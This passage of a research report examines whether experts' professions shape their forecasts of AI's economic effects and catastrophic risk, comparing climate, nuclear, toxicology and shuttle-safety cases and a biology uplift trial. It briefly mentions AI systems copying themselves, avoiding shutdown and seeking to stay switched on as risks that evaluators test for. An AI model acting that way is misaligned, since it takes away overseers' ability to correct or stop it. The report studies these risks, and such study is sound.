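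### Forecasts of what AI will do to the economy

Groups that agree about AI itself can still disagree about its effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared 69 economists with 52 "AI experts", 27 of them working in the AI industry and 25 in AI policy. Participants first gave their overall forecasts, then forecasts for a rapid-progress scenario in which AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks by 2030.

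| Median forecast for around 2050 | Economists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth, overall view | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Yearly GDP growth, rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Unemployment, rapid AI progress | 6% | 8% |
| Workers' share of economic output, rapid AI progress | 45% | 40% |
| Median household income, rapid AI progress | $100,000 | $95,000 |

The two groups' overall growth forecasts for 2030 were practically identical. Their forecasts differed when the question assumed rapid progress and looked further ahead. In that case the economists expected growth of 3.5% a year and the other group expected 5.3%. An economy doubles in about 20 years at the lower rate and in less than 14 at the higher one. Superforecasters (4.0%) and the public (4.5%) also expected faster growth than the economists did.

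The economists drew their reasons from their own subject, pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity and that shortages of energy and chips could also slow AI down. Karger and colleagues calculated that the economists disagreed with each other mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

If other professions behave the same way, a security engineer might agree with everyone else's forecast of what AI systems will be able to do by 2030 but give a very different estimate of the damage criminals could do with them. A survey only about capabilities would not reveal this difference.

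There are reasons to be cautious about the economists' results. Disagreement within each group was larger than the gap between groups, and the typical economist's own range for growth under rapid progress ran from 1% to 7%, which includes the AI experts' 5.3%. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited completed the survey, and Karger and colleagues later excluded some of those 147. The gap might also reflect who goes to work in AI more than professional knowledge, since people who expect AI to transform the economy have more reason to join the industry.

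### Forecasts of extinction

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, domain experts and generalist forecasters disagreed strongly about threats to humanity. Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament's estimate of a roughly 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century, but that single figure doesn't show the disagreement between the two groups.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute studied the reasons for this disagreement, and published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to debate whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried participants were all domain experts, found through the wider effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.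 Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for the sources of their disagreement.

The median worried participant gave this a 25% chance at the start and 20% at the end, while the median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to outside events, namely the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

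Neither lack of effort nor misunderstanding explains the result. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%.

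The institute also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

These effects are small partly because people's forecasts already account for the possible outcomes. Suppose a worried participant puts the risk at 25%, but would lower that to 6.2% if a certain reassuring event occurred, which they think has a 20% chance of happening. If the event does not occur, which is more likely, their estimate should rise by less than five points, to 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

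The participants disagreed about how quickly AI would far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond to the danger. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being.

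Machine-learning researchers have relevant knowledge about the first two of these disagreements, but not much about the others. People who have managed an epidemic or kept a region supplied with food and power during a disaster would know more about how hard it is to kill everyone and how societies respond. They wouldn't necessarily side with the sceptics, because they may have seen how quickly essential services fail when several things go wrong together.

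Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, found a similar pattern among guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to break the guests' arguments into premises, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and rarely disputed current facts.

One of the optimists was the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argued that countermeasures always follow new technology, and that a personal AI assistant would block manipulative messages much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks advanced AI is impossible to control permanently, replied in effect that permanent safety would require software that never has a bug. He added that people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity but would get no second chance with superintelligent AI.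 Security engineers have experience relevant to both arguments, since they see how long defenders take to catch up with a new kind of attack and which mistakes organisations recover from.

None of this shows how much profession matters, because "superforecaster" is not a job and the institute chose its participants for their disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closer. It reports a survey in which 111 AI experts rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with average scores by type of work.

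| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AI that beats the best human scientists at research is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

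Academics and industry staff gave similar answers, as they did in LEAP, but safety researchers gave very different ones. The experts who knew least about AI safety concepts were also the least concerned. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on.

Field concludes that the basic concepts of AI safety need to be explained better. But reading about AI safety may make people worried, or worried people may be more likely to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the survey came through a single fellowship programme, which probably attracts people who already take the risk seriously. There were also very few safety researchers. Their average score for every statement is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered.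 The survey's overall response rate was 10%.

LEAP has no separate category for safety researchers. They are spread across its computer scientists, company staff and policy researchers, so comparing the four professions can't reveal a split like the one Field found. Reweighting LEAP's answers to correct for ties to effective altruism hardly changed its forecasts of AI progress, such as those about driverless cars, but those ties may matter much more for questions about catastrophe. The institute found its worried participants through the effective altruism community, and they put the risk of extinction far higher than the sceptics did.

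### Forecasts of smaller disasters

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of LEAP's ninth survey, which covered harm from AI and ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. For one question, respondents estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

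The superforecasters were therefore slightly more pessimistic than the experts about a disaster of this size, although most of the 2023 sceptics about extinction were superforecasters. The panels had different members, and AI had progressed for three years between them. Still, a person can consistently expect a serious accident and doubt that AI will kill everyone. An underwriter, for instance, might raise the estimate for one kind of disaster and lower it for the other.

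Panellists most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Infrastructure operators and security engineers deal with the first two causes every day, but the panellists who answered were computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers.

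For several other questions, the panellists considered both slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
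| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | About 30% | 67% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Reported cybercrime losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure, so experts expect them to more than double again by 2031 even if AI progresses slowly. If AI progresses rapidly, they see a one-in-four chance that losses will reach $93 billion or more. Many mentioned deepfakes and personalised messages, and those with the highest forecasts argued that AI helps attackers more than defenders. Security engineers could test that argument against their experience of defending systems, and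 insurers could compare the loss forecasts with the claims they receive.

On the survey's political questions, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two of eight large democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

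The Forecasting Research Institute's summary compares experts, superforecasters and the public, but does not break down the experts' answers by profession. It therefore can't show whether, for example, economists expect less damage from AI than company staff do.

The MIT Delphi produced much higher figures. Its panellists put the chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm between late 2025 and late 2030 at 21.5%, and they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing such harm. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments put catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The figures do not measure the same thing, so the gap does not show that one set of experts is hundreds of times more worried than another.

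In the Delphi, a catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Saeri and colleagues compare the Delphi figure with a tournament figure that uses a threshold of 800 million deaths. The Delphi figure is also a mean, while the LEAP figures are medians.

The definitions don't account for the whole difference. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance of a harm event by 2050 and, if one happens, a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 15% chance by 2031 of an AI disaster of any kind, with a threshold of 50 deaths or the same $100 billion. The Delphi panel gave a higher figure for a single type of risk over about the same period, with a much higher threshold for deaths. Intangible harms could explain part of this, and so could self-selection, since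 Saeri and colleagues suspect that volunteers are more worried than average.

Delphi panellists also rated the severity of only the risks they had expertise in. This could raise the figures, because people may choose to study a risk that they already consider serious. But specialists can be less worried than everyone else. The risk of people relying too heavily on AI or using it unsafely ranked eighth when all the panellists could choose their top concerns from the full list, and twentieth in the specialists' severity ratings. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's own field may stand out more, or that the severity scale did not capture something people cared about.

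Both panels consist largely of researchers and policy specialists, yet their figures differ more than those of any two professions within LEAP seem to. The definition of harm and the method of recruitment can evidently affect the answers more than the respondents' jobs do. Anyone who surveys underwriters or operators will need to ask one of the existing groups exactly the same questions for the comparison to be useful.

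### Would a fifth profession agree too?

Even if LEAP's four professions agree, it doesn't follow that a fifth probably would, because the four aren't a fair sample of all professions. Murphy and colleagues chose them because policymakers consult them about AI. People in these professions follow the same news and often know each other's work. In their written reasons, panellists cite METR's measurements, Waymo's growth and AI companies' investment plans, all of which anyone can look up. An incident responder could cite the same sources, but would also know about break-ins that the victims never made public.

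The survey itself may bring people's answers closer together. Sarma and colleagues list anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, among the weaknesses of expert surveys. LEAP shows everyone the same past figures before they answer. For the question about work hours, panellists saw that generative AI was assisting with 2% of those hours, which the source later revised to between 1.6% and 6.6%. People from four professions who all start from 2% may give more similar answers than they would have on their own. But giving everyone the same facts is a sensible way to remove differences that come only from ignorance, and a fifth profession would see the same figures.

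LEAP has compared its experts with two groups from outside the four professions, and both differed from the experts more than the professions differed from each other. Superforecasters gave significantly different answers on about 30% of the forecasts. The public expected less progress on most questions and was much less inclined to expect a major disaster. These differences aren't quite comparable with those between professions, because pooling all the experts makes small differences easier to detect. The public is also a poor stand-in for power engineers or actuaries, who have expert knowledge. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the public's answers, because when Murphy and colleagues split people by forecasting record, neither half consistently expected more progress.

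The subject of the questions limits the inference even more. LEAP's first three surveys covered general AI progress, AI in science, and the adoption and social effects of AI. The 408 comparisons include forecasts about mathematics tests, drug sales and ride-hailing trips, and a hospital technician has no obvious reason to disagree with an economist about any of them. The two might disagree about whether the hospital could keep treating patients after an AI system had corrupted its records. The economists' study comes closest so far to testing a profession on its own subject, and in that study the gap between groups widened as the assumed changes became more extreme.

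## In other fields, does a person's profession change their risk estimates?

A person's profession often changes their risk estimates, but the size of the gap varies widely. Researchers have compared natural scientists with economists on climate damage, biologists with physicists on nuclear waste, and toxicologists in industry with toxicologists in universities. An inquiry into a space shuttle accident compared engineers with their managers and found their estimates a thousand times apart. The people in these cases had few or no past disasters of the same kind to count, so their estimates are a better guide to questions about AI catastrophe than LEAP's forecasts of ride-hailing trips.

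### Nineteen interviews about climate damage

In the early 1990s the economist William Nordhaus interviewed 19 people, including himself, about how global warming would affect the world economy. *Expert opinion on climate change* (Nordhaus 1994) reports an enormous range of answers and large differences between disciplines. The panel had ten economists, four other social scientists, and five natural scientists, according to *The Wisdom of the Economic Crowd* (Howard and Sylvan 2016). The panelists gave a low estimate, a best guess, and a high estimate of the loss in world output under each of three scenarios, including warming of 3°C by 2090 and of 6°C by 2090.

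Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, list the answers of the 18 people who completed this part.

| Average best guess of lost world output | 3°C by 2090 | 6°C by 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0% | 38.5% |
| Environmental economists | 6.6% | 13.3% |
| Others, mostly mainstream economists | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| All 18 respondents | 3.6% | 10.4% |

The natural scientists expected roughly nine times as much damage from 3°C of warming as the mainstream economists did. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (Keen, Lenton and colleagues, 2021) gives the ratio as 30. However, the sentence it quotes from Nordhaus is about the potential for a "calamitous outcome", so the factor of 30 probably describes the chance of a disaster, not the expected loss. Nordhaus asked about that chance separately, defining a disaster as the loss of a quarter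 of world output. For 3°C of warming, Howard and Sylvan give the panel's mean answer as 4.8% and its median as 0.5%.

Even the ninefold gap depends on very few people. The natural scientists' averages match the answers of two respondents, whose best guesses for 3°C were 21% and 5%. The environmental economists' averages match three respondents, who said 16.3%, 1.9% and 1.5%. Without the 16.3% answer, environmental economists would look much like the mainstream economists. One climate scientist refused to give any figures and marvelled that economists could turn a single global temperature into an estimate of economic loss.

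Part of the disagreement was about what to count as damage. Roughgarden and Schneider found that people with high estimates tended to place more of the damage outside the national accounts, which record goods and services that people buy and sell. The extinction of a species may hardly affect those accounts. One economist told Nordhaus that the existence of species had no value in itself: "I don't care about ants except for drugs."

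The professions also made different assumptions. According to Keen and colleagues, Nordhaus made his own first estimate in 1991 by dividing the American economy into sectors. He judged that climate change would hardly affect about 87% of the economy, including manufacturing, finance and government, largely because the work happens indoors. From the remaining sectors he calculated a loss of about 0.25% of national income for 3°C of warming, which he raised to around 1% to allow for effects he couldn't measure. Keen and colleagues object that floods and fires also destroy factories, and that indoor work stops if a city becomes too hot to live in. They also criticise economists for leaving out tipping points, such as the irreversible melting of an ice sheet.

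Climate scientists knew more about how the physical world might change, and economists knew more about how trade and investment respond when it does. Nordhaus asked every respondent to estimate the economic loss from warming, so each had to guess at the part they knew less about. Machine-learning researchers face much the same problem when they estimate the probability of catastrophe for an AI survey.

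Nordhaus's DICE model calculates the carbon tax that best balances the cost of climate change against the cost of cutting emissions. When Roughgarden and Schneider replaced its damage estimates with those of the natural scientists, the calculated tax rose about sixfold.

Nordhaus had also used the survey in his own work with the model, but he left out the three highest and three lowest answers. On the 3°C question, this halves the average best guess from 3.6% to 1.8%. It also removes both natural scientists who answered, because their estimates were among the three highest, so their profession took part in the survey but is missing from its result.

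### A larger survey and a smaller gap

*The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (Pindyck, 2016) reports a much larger survey. Robert Pindyck, an MIT economist, emailed 6,833 people who had written highly cited publications on climate change in the previous ten years. About 1,000 replied. He dropped about 400 responses that were incomplete or made no sense, such as probabilities above one, and then removed the most extreme answers, which left 534.

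Respondents estimated how much climate change would most likely reduce world output in 2066 if governments took no further action, and the probability that the loss would be at least 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. They also stated whether their expertise was mainly in economics or in climate science. Among those who answered all the necessary questions, the 113 economists' estimates of the most likely loss averaged 8.6%, and the 220 climate scientists' averaged 12.1%. For 2150, the averages were 29.0% and 31.5%.

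The scientists were still more pessimistic, but their average for 2066 was only 1.4 times the economists'. The scientists' average was close to that of Nordhaus's two natural scientists, whereas the economists' average was almost six times that of his mainstream group. This comparison is rough because the two surveys asked different questions. But in a survey completed by 365 people who had published on climate change in leading economics journals, Howard and Sylvan also found that economists had become more pessimistic since the 1990s. Most of Nordhaus's economists, by contrast, worked mainly on other subjects. Economists who study the climate may think more like climate scientists, in which case the important difference is specialisation, not profession.

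Pindyck used the answers to calculate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage done by emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide. His version is an average over a large cut in emissions:

social cost of carbon = value of avoiding losses of 20% or more ÷ emissions cut needed to avoid them

In one of his invented examples, an expert sees a 5% chance of a 20% loss and a 4% chance of a 50% loss. Avoiding both outcomes has a present value of $89 trillion and requires cutting 1.1 trillion tonnes, with future tonnes discounted like future money. Dividing the dollars by the tonnes gives $81 a tonne.

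Pindyck used two methods to turn the survey answers into a figure for each profession. He calculated the cost for each person separately and averaged the results, and he also pooled each group's answers and fitted one probability curve to them. He tried several shapes of curve.

| Social cost of carbon, dollars per tonne | Economists | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated for each person, then averaged | 174 | 316 |
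| Pooled answers, gamma curve | 149 | 200 |
| Pooled answers, lognormal curve | 262 | 260 |
| Pooled answers, Frechet curve | 348 | 270 |

Depending on the method, the climate scientists' figure is almost twice the economists' figure, about the same, or about a fifth lower. The curves differ mainly in how much probability they give to extreme losses, which account for most of the cost. The discount rate, which sets how much less a future dollar counts than one today, also differed. Pindyck used 3% for everyone in the separate calculations, but each group's own average for the pooled ones, and the economists' average was lower. (A fourth curve gave far lower costs for both groups, but it fitted the answers poorly and Pindyck sets it aside.)

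Respondents' estimates differed more consistently by confidence than by profession. Pindyck asked people to rate their confidence in their probabilities from 1 to 5. The pooled costs were $108 to $138 for those who chose 3 or higher, compared with $209 to $295 for all respondents. Answers also varied so widely within each profession that knowing someone was an economist would not have predicted their answer with any precision. The climate scientists' answers varied even more than the economists'.

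### Two panels on the same earthquakes

Panels drawn from the same professions can also produce very different estimates. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the US nuclear regulator, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which electricity companies fund, each estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear power plants in the eastern United States. Strong earthquakes are rare there, and the record is short. Both organisations relied on earth scientists, but their results for the same sites were very different.

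Livermore questioned its experts individually, while EPRI organised its own into teams, and the two combined the answers differently. Because the sponsors also had different interests, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of procedure, but a difference in training is an unlikely explanation for the gap. If Livermore had used geologists and EPRI had used engineers, people could easily have blamed the gap on their professions. The same mistake is possible with AI, since the MIT Delphi and LEAP drew on similar professions but produced very different figures.

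### Biologists, physicists and nuclear waste

*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear waste and separated the effect of their field from that of their employer. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They were also more worried about the environment generally, wanted stricter environmental management, and objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not agreed to them.

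Risk estimates also differed by employer, whatever the scientist's field. Scientists at universities and in state and local government saw greater nuclear risks than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private research laboratories. Field and employer therefore both widened the gap between a university biologist and a physicist at a private laboratory. These differences were statistically significant, but even modest differences can be in a sample this large.

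Training could plausibly explain the gap between fields. Biologists learn how radiation damages cells, while engineers learn how containers and barriers block it. But people who already worry about the environment may also be more likely to study biology. The objection to imposing risks without consent is a moral view that people can reach without training in biology.

Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006), in *From Experts’ Beliefs to Safety Standards*, explain why radiation leaves so much room for such views. Scientists have good evidence about high doses but much less about very low ones, for which there are three competing accounts: radiation is harmless below some threshold, the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, starting from zero, or small doses do more harm than a proportional relationship would predict. Regulators' choice of account could change public spending by more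 than a trillion dollars.

Supporters of nuclear programmes often argued that the proportional model, in which cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, overstated the danger of low doses. Critics often argued that it understated the danger. In 2005 a US National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed the evidence and concluded that the case for the model had become stronger, although uncertainty remained. If the committee was right, both camps had been wrong about low doses, in opposite directions. Adding more people from either camp to a panel would have changed its average estimate without necessarily making it more accurate.

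### Toxicologists in industry and universities

Surveys of toxicologists come closer to isolating the employer's influence, because everyone in them belongs to the same profession. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, summarises an American survey of 170 members of the Society of Toxicology, which was published in full in 1992. The researchers and their colleagues then ran similar surveys with 150 respondents in Canada in 1993 and 312 in Britain in 1994.

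Animal tests are one of the main ways to find out whether a chemical is dangerous. All three surveys included a statement that if a study finds evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure that it will cause cancer in humans. *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) gives the American and Canadian results, and *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) gives the British ones.

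| Agreed that cancer in animals means cancer in humans | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain | 30% | 39% | 35% |

In every country, toxicologists in industry were the least likely to agree. The gap between industry and universities was 27 percentage points in the United States, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. By a rough calculation, neither the Canadian nor the British gap would be statistically significant alone, but three gaps in the same direction would be unlikely to occur by chance.

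A more general statement, which did not mention cancer, was that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. In Britain, 52% of industry toxicologists agreed with it, compared with 37% of academics. When the statement was about animal tests that find cancer, agreement was 22 points lower among industry toxicologists and slightly higher among academics. In Canada, the two groups answered the general statement similarly but again differed on the one about cancer.

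This looks like self-interest, since a finding of cancer can end a product's sale. But it could also come from experience with product testing, which people in industry do more of. Animal tests for cancer often use very high doses, and 86% of all the British toxicologists agreed that such tests overstate the danger to humans because some effects occur only at those doses. People in industry may have seen more of these false alarms, in which case their scepticism would reflect knowledge that academics lacked.

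Slovic and colleagues warn that the groups differed in other ways. Academics did more research and had less experience of risk assessment. In Britain, women made up 38% of the university respondents but 23% of those in industry, and women were more likely than men to rate the risk as moderate or high for 27 of the 29 hazards in the survey. Some of the apparent effect of employers could therefore be due to the different proportions of women in the groups.

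In the Canadian survey, toxicologists who rated one hazard as dangerous also tended to give high ratings to others, even when the hazards had nothing in common. Ratings of nuclear power plants had a correlation of 0.32 with ratings of street drugs, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Facts about reactors would not explain that correlation. The survey also covered values, and toxicologists' average hazard ratings had a correlation of 0.25 with the belief that people in authority tend to abuse their power. This link is real but weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation in toxicologists' average ratings.

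Toxicologists also disagreed about technical evidence. Slovic and colleagues showed the Canadians the results of four experiments on an unnamed chemical, with male and female rats and mice, and asked how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. An official American panel had already judged the same experiments. Only eight Canadians, about 6% of respondents, agreed with the panel's majority on all four, as did eight British toxicologists, under 3% of respondents there. People with the same training could reach different conclusions from the same results, even without the influence of their employers or values.

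*Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues that worldviews and values influence scientists as they do everyone else, particularly when scientists work at the limits of their expertise. Every profession is at those limits for at least part of the question of AI catastrophe.

### Engineers, managers and the space shuttle

The space shuttle is the only one of these cases with a clear outcome. In January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, wrote an appendix on the shuttle's reliability for the commission's report. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The high estimates came from working engineers and the low ones from NASA management.

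Feynman pointed out that, by the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one. He suggested that the managers may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep their funding, or that they may have believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their own engineers.

The range safety official, whose job was to protect people on the ground if a rocket went off course, based his estimate on past failures. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Many of those were early flights of new designs, so he thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature rocket. With special care, a failure rate slightly below 1 in 100 might be possible, but 1 in 1,000 probably was not. His estimate required a list of comparable rockets and some judgement about how the shuttle differed from them, but no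 detailed knowledge of the shuttle's engines.

By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had flown 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, first Challenger and then Columbia in 2003, a rate of about 1 loss in 68 flights. The chance of losing at least two would have been about 39% if the true risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, and roughly one in a million if it had been 1 in 100,000.

This comparison is a little unfair to the managers, because Challenger was already lost when Feynman collected the estimates, and the accident may have made the engineers more pessimistic. A fairer test uses only the 110 later flights, one of which ended in disaster. The engineers' figure implied a 67% chance of at least one loss in those flights, and the managers' figure about 0.1%. NASA also changed the shuttle after the accident, which should have favoured the lower estimate.

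The engineers and the safety official were therefore much closer to the truth. This doesn't show that people who do practical work always give better estimates. Managers and engineers worked for the same agency, and many managers had trained as engineers, but their current jobs differed. The engineers dealt with cracked turbine blades and worn seals, while the managers had to defend a launch schedule and a budget. A survey that recorded only training might have put both groups in the same category.

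Two losses in 135 flights are enough to rule out a risk of 1 in 100,000, but too few to show whether 1 in 50 was a better estimate than 1 in 100.

### Which AI questions are likely to divide professions?

In these cases, professions and employers divided people most when experts disagreed about how the harm comes about. Physicists and biologists agree on how much radiation a piece of waste gives off because they can measure it, but they had far more room to disagree about what a tiny dose does to a human body over forty years. LEAP's questions about driverless cars and drug sales are also about things that are relatively easy to measure. Questions about whether AI systems will develop dangerous goals, or how a society would cope with a month without electronic payments, are harder to settle by measurement, so they are more likely to divide professions.

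Barke and colleagues warn against generalising too freely from radiation, where the dispute had been unusually bitter for decades. The dispute over AI extinction also has established camps, but the risk of an AI-assisted attack on a hospital is less politicised. Differences between professions about that risk would be more likely to come from what people know about hospitals and attackers, and less from which camp they belong to.

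Feedback also matters, because people who regularly find out whether they were right find it harder to keep a convenient belief. The shuttle engineers had seen very few flights, but they could learn from inspections and test failures. A toxicologist who approves a chemical may never learn whether it gave anyone cancer. People in some of the professions missing from AI surveys get frequent feedback about ordinary failures, but nobody gets feedback about AI catastrophes, and it is unclear whether experience with ordinary failures helps people estimate the risk of catastrophes.

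A stake in the answer can push risk estimates up or down. AI company staff may have reasons to play down the danger of their products, or to play up their power. A consultant who sells protection against cyberattacks earns more when customers are frightened, while a hospital's head of security may not want to admit how exposed the hospital is. Both would appear in a survey as security engineers. The toxicology results suggest that organisers should record each respondent's employer as well as their profession, because the average of the two groups' estimates could look moderate even if each group leaned towards its own interest.

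## Are practitioners more accurate than other forecasters?

People usually predict events in their own field better than the general public does, but they don't reliably beat generalists with a good forecasting record. In the test most relevant to AI risk so far, virologists made the worst predictions even though they knew the work best. Evidence from pandemics, politics and conservation suggests that a person's standing or job title is a poor guide to their accuracy, and testing people individually works better.

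### Virologists and a trial of beginners

One fear about AI is that chatbots could help untrained people make biological weapons. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a trial to measure how much chatbots help beginners in a laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). In the trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks. A random half had the internet but no chatbots. The others also had the leading language models of the time, with some safety filters switched off. Apart from safety training and a short course on using chatbots, nobody taught them anything or told them which materials to choose.

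The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that model making a virus: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing virus particles. Of the 77 people with chatbots, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they came in. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) gives the median forecasts.

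| Beginners completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters' forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups overestimated how well people with chatbots would do, and the virologists were much further off than the superforecasters. Even if the true success rate had been the superforecasters' 16%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been below 1%.

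Because there were only 17 virologists, some of the gap between the groups could be luck. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else and found p-values of 0.065 for the chatbot group and 0.179 for the internet group. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups did not really differ, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. When they compared superforecasters with all the experts, the p-values were 0.239 and 0.727. They redrew their sample at random many times, and the three groups stayed in the same order in just over three quarters of the draws.

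The virologists look worse in Parry and colleagues' ranking of everyone on 12 questions about the trial. None of them made the top 15, which consisted of ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If virologists had been as accurate as the others, the chance of this would have been about 1.5%. But Parry and colleagues admit that the cut-off was arbitrary, and this is only one trial.

The virologists mainly misjudged beginners' ability rather than the effect of AI. Their median forecasts imply that chatbots would raise the success rate by a third, from 30% to 40%, while the superforecasters' medians imply that chatbots would double it. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in the trial and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The virologists may have been closer than the superforecasters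 on the relative effect of AI.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that in 2028 people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The estimate from the 15 most accurate forecasters fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

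These changes are small given how wrong the forecasts of the trial were. An outbreak also depends on whether anyone wants to cause one, whether they can get the materials and how far the disease spreads, and the trial tested none of these. When forecasters imagined a future trial in which 25% of people with chatbots and 5% of people without them succeeded, their median forecast for the outbreak rose only to 0.7%. A profession could therefore be much better or worse than others at estimating one step towards a disaster and still give a similar figure for the disaster itself.

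### Why experts might overrate beginners

Parry and colleagues did not test why the virologists were so far off. One possible reason is that the virologists had forgotten how hard the skills were to learn. A virologist no longer thinks about how to hold a pipette or keep bacteria out of a dish, so a list of instructions may look easier to follow than it is. Virologists also mostly see beginners who chose to study biology and have a supervisor and colleagues to ask, and the students who could not do the work have usually left.

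Small errors about each task also multiply, so an expert who somewhat overestimates a beginner's chance at each task will overestimate the chance of completing the whole sequence by a much larger factor. If a beginner has a 70% chance of completing each of three unrelated tasks, the chance of completing all three is 34%. If the chance for each is 40%, it is 6%.

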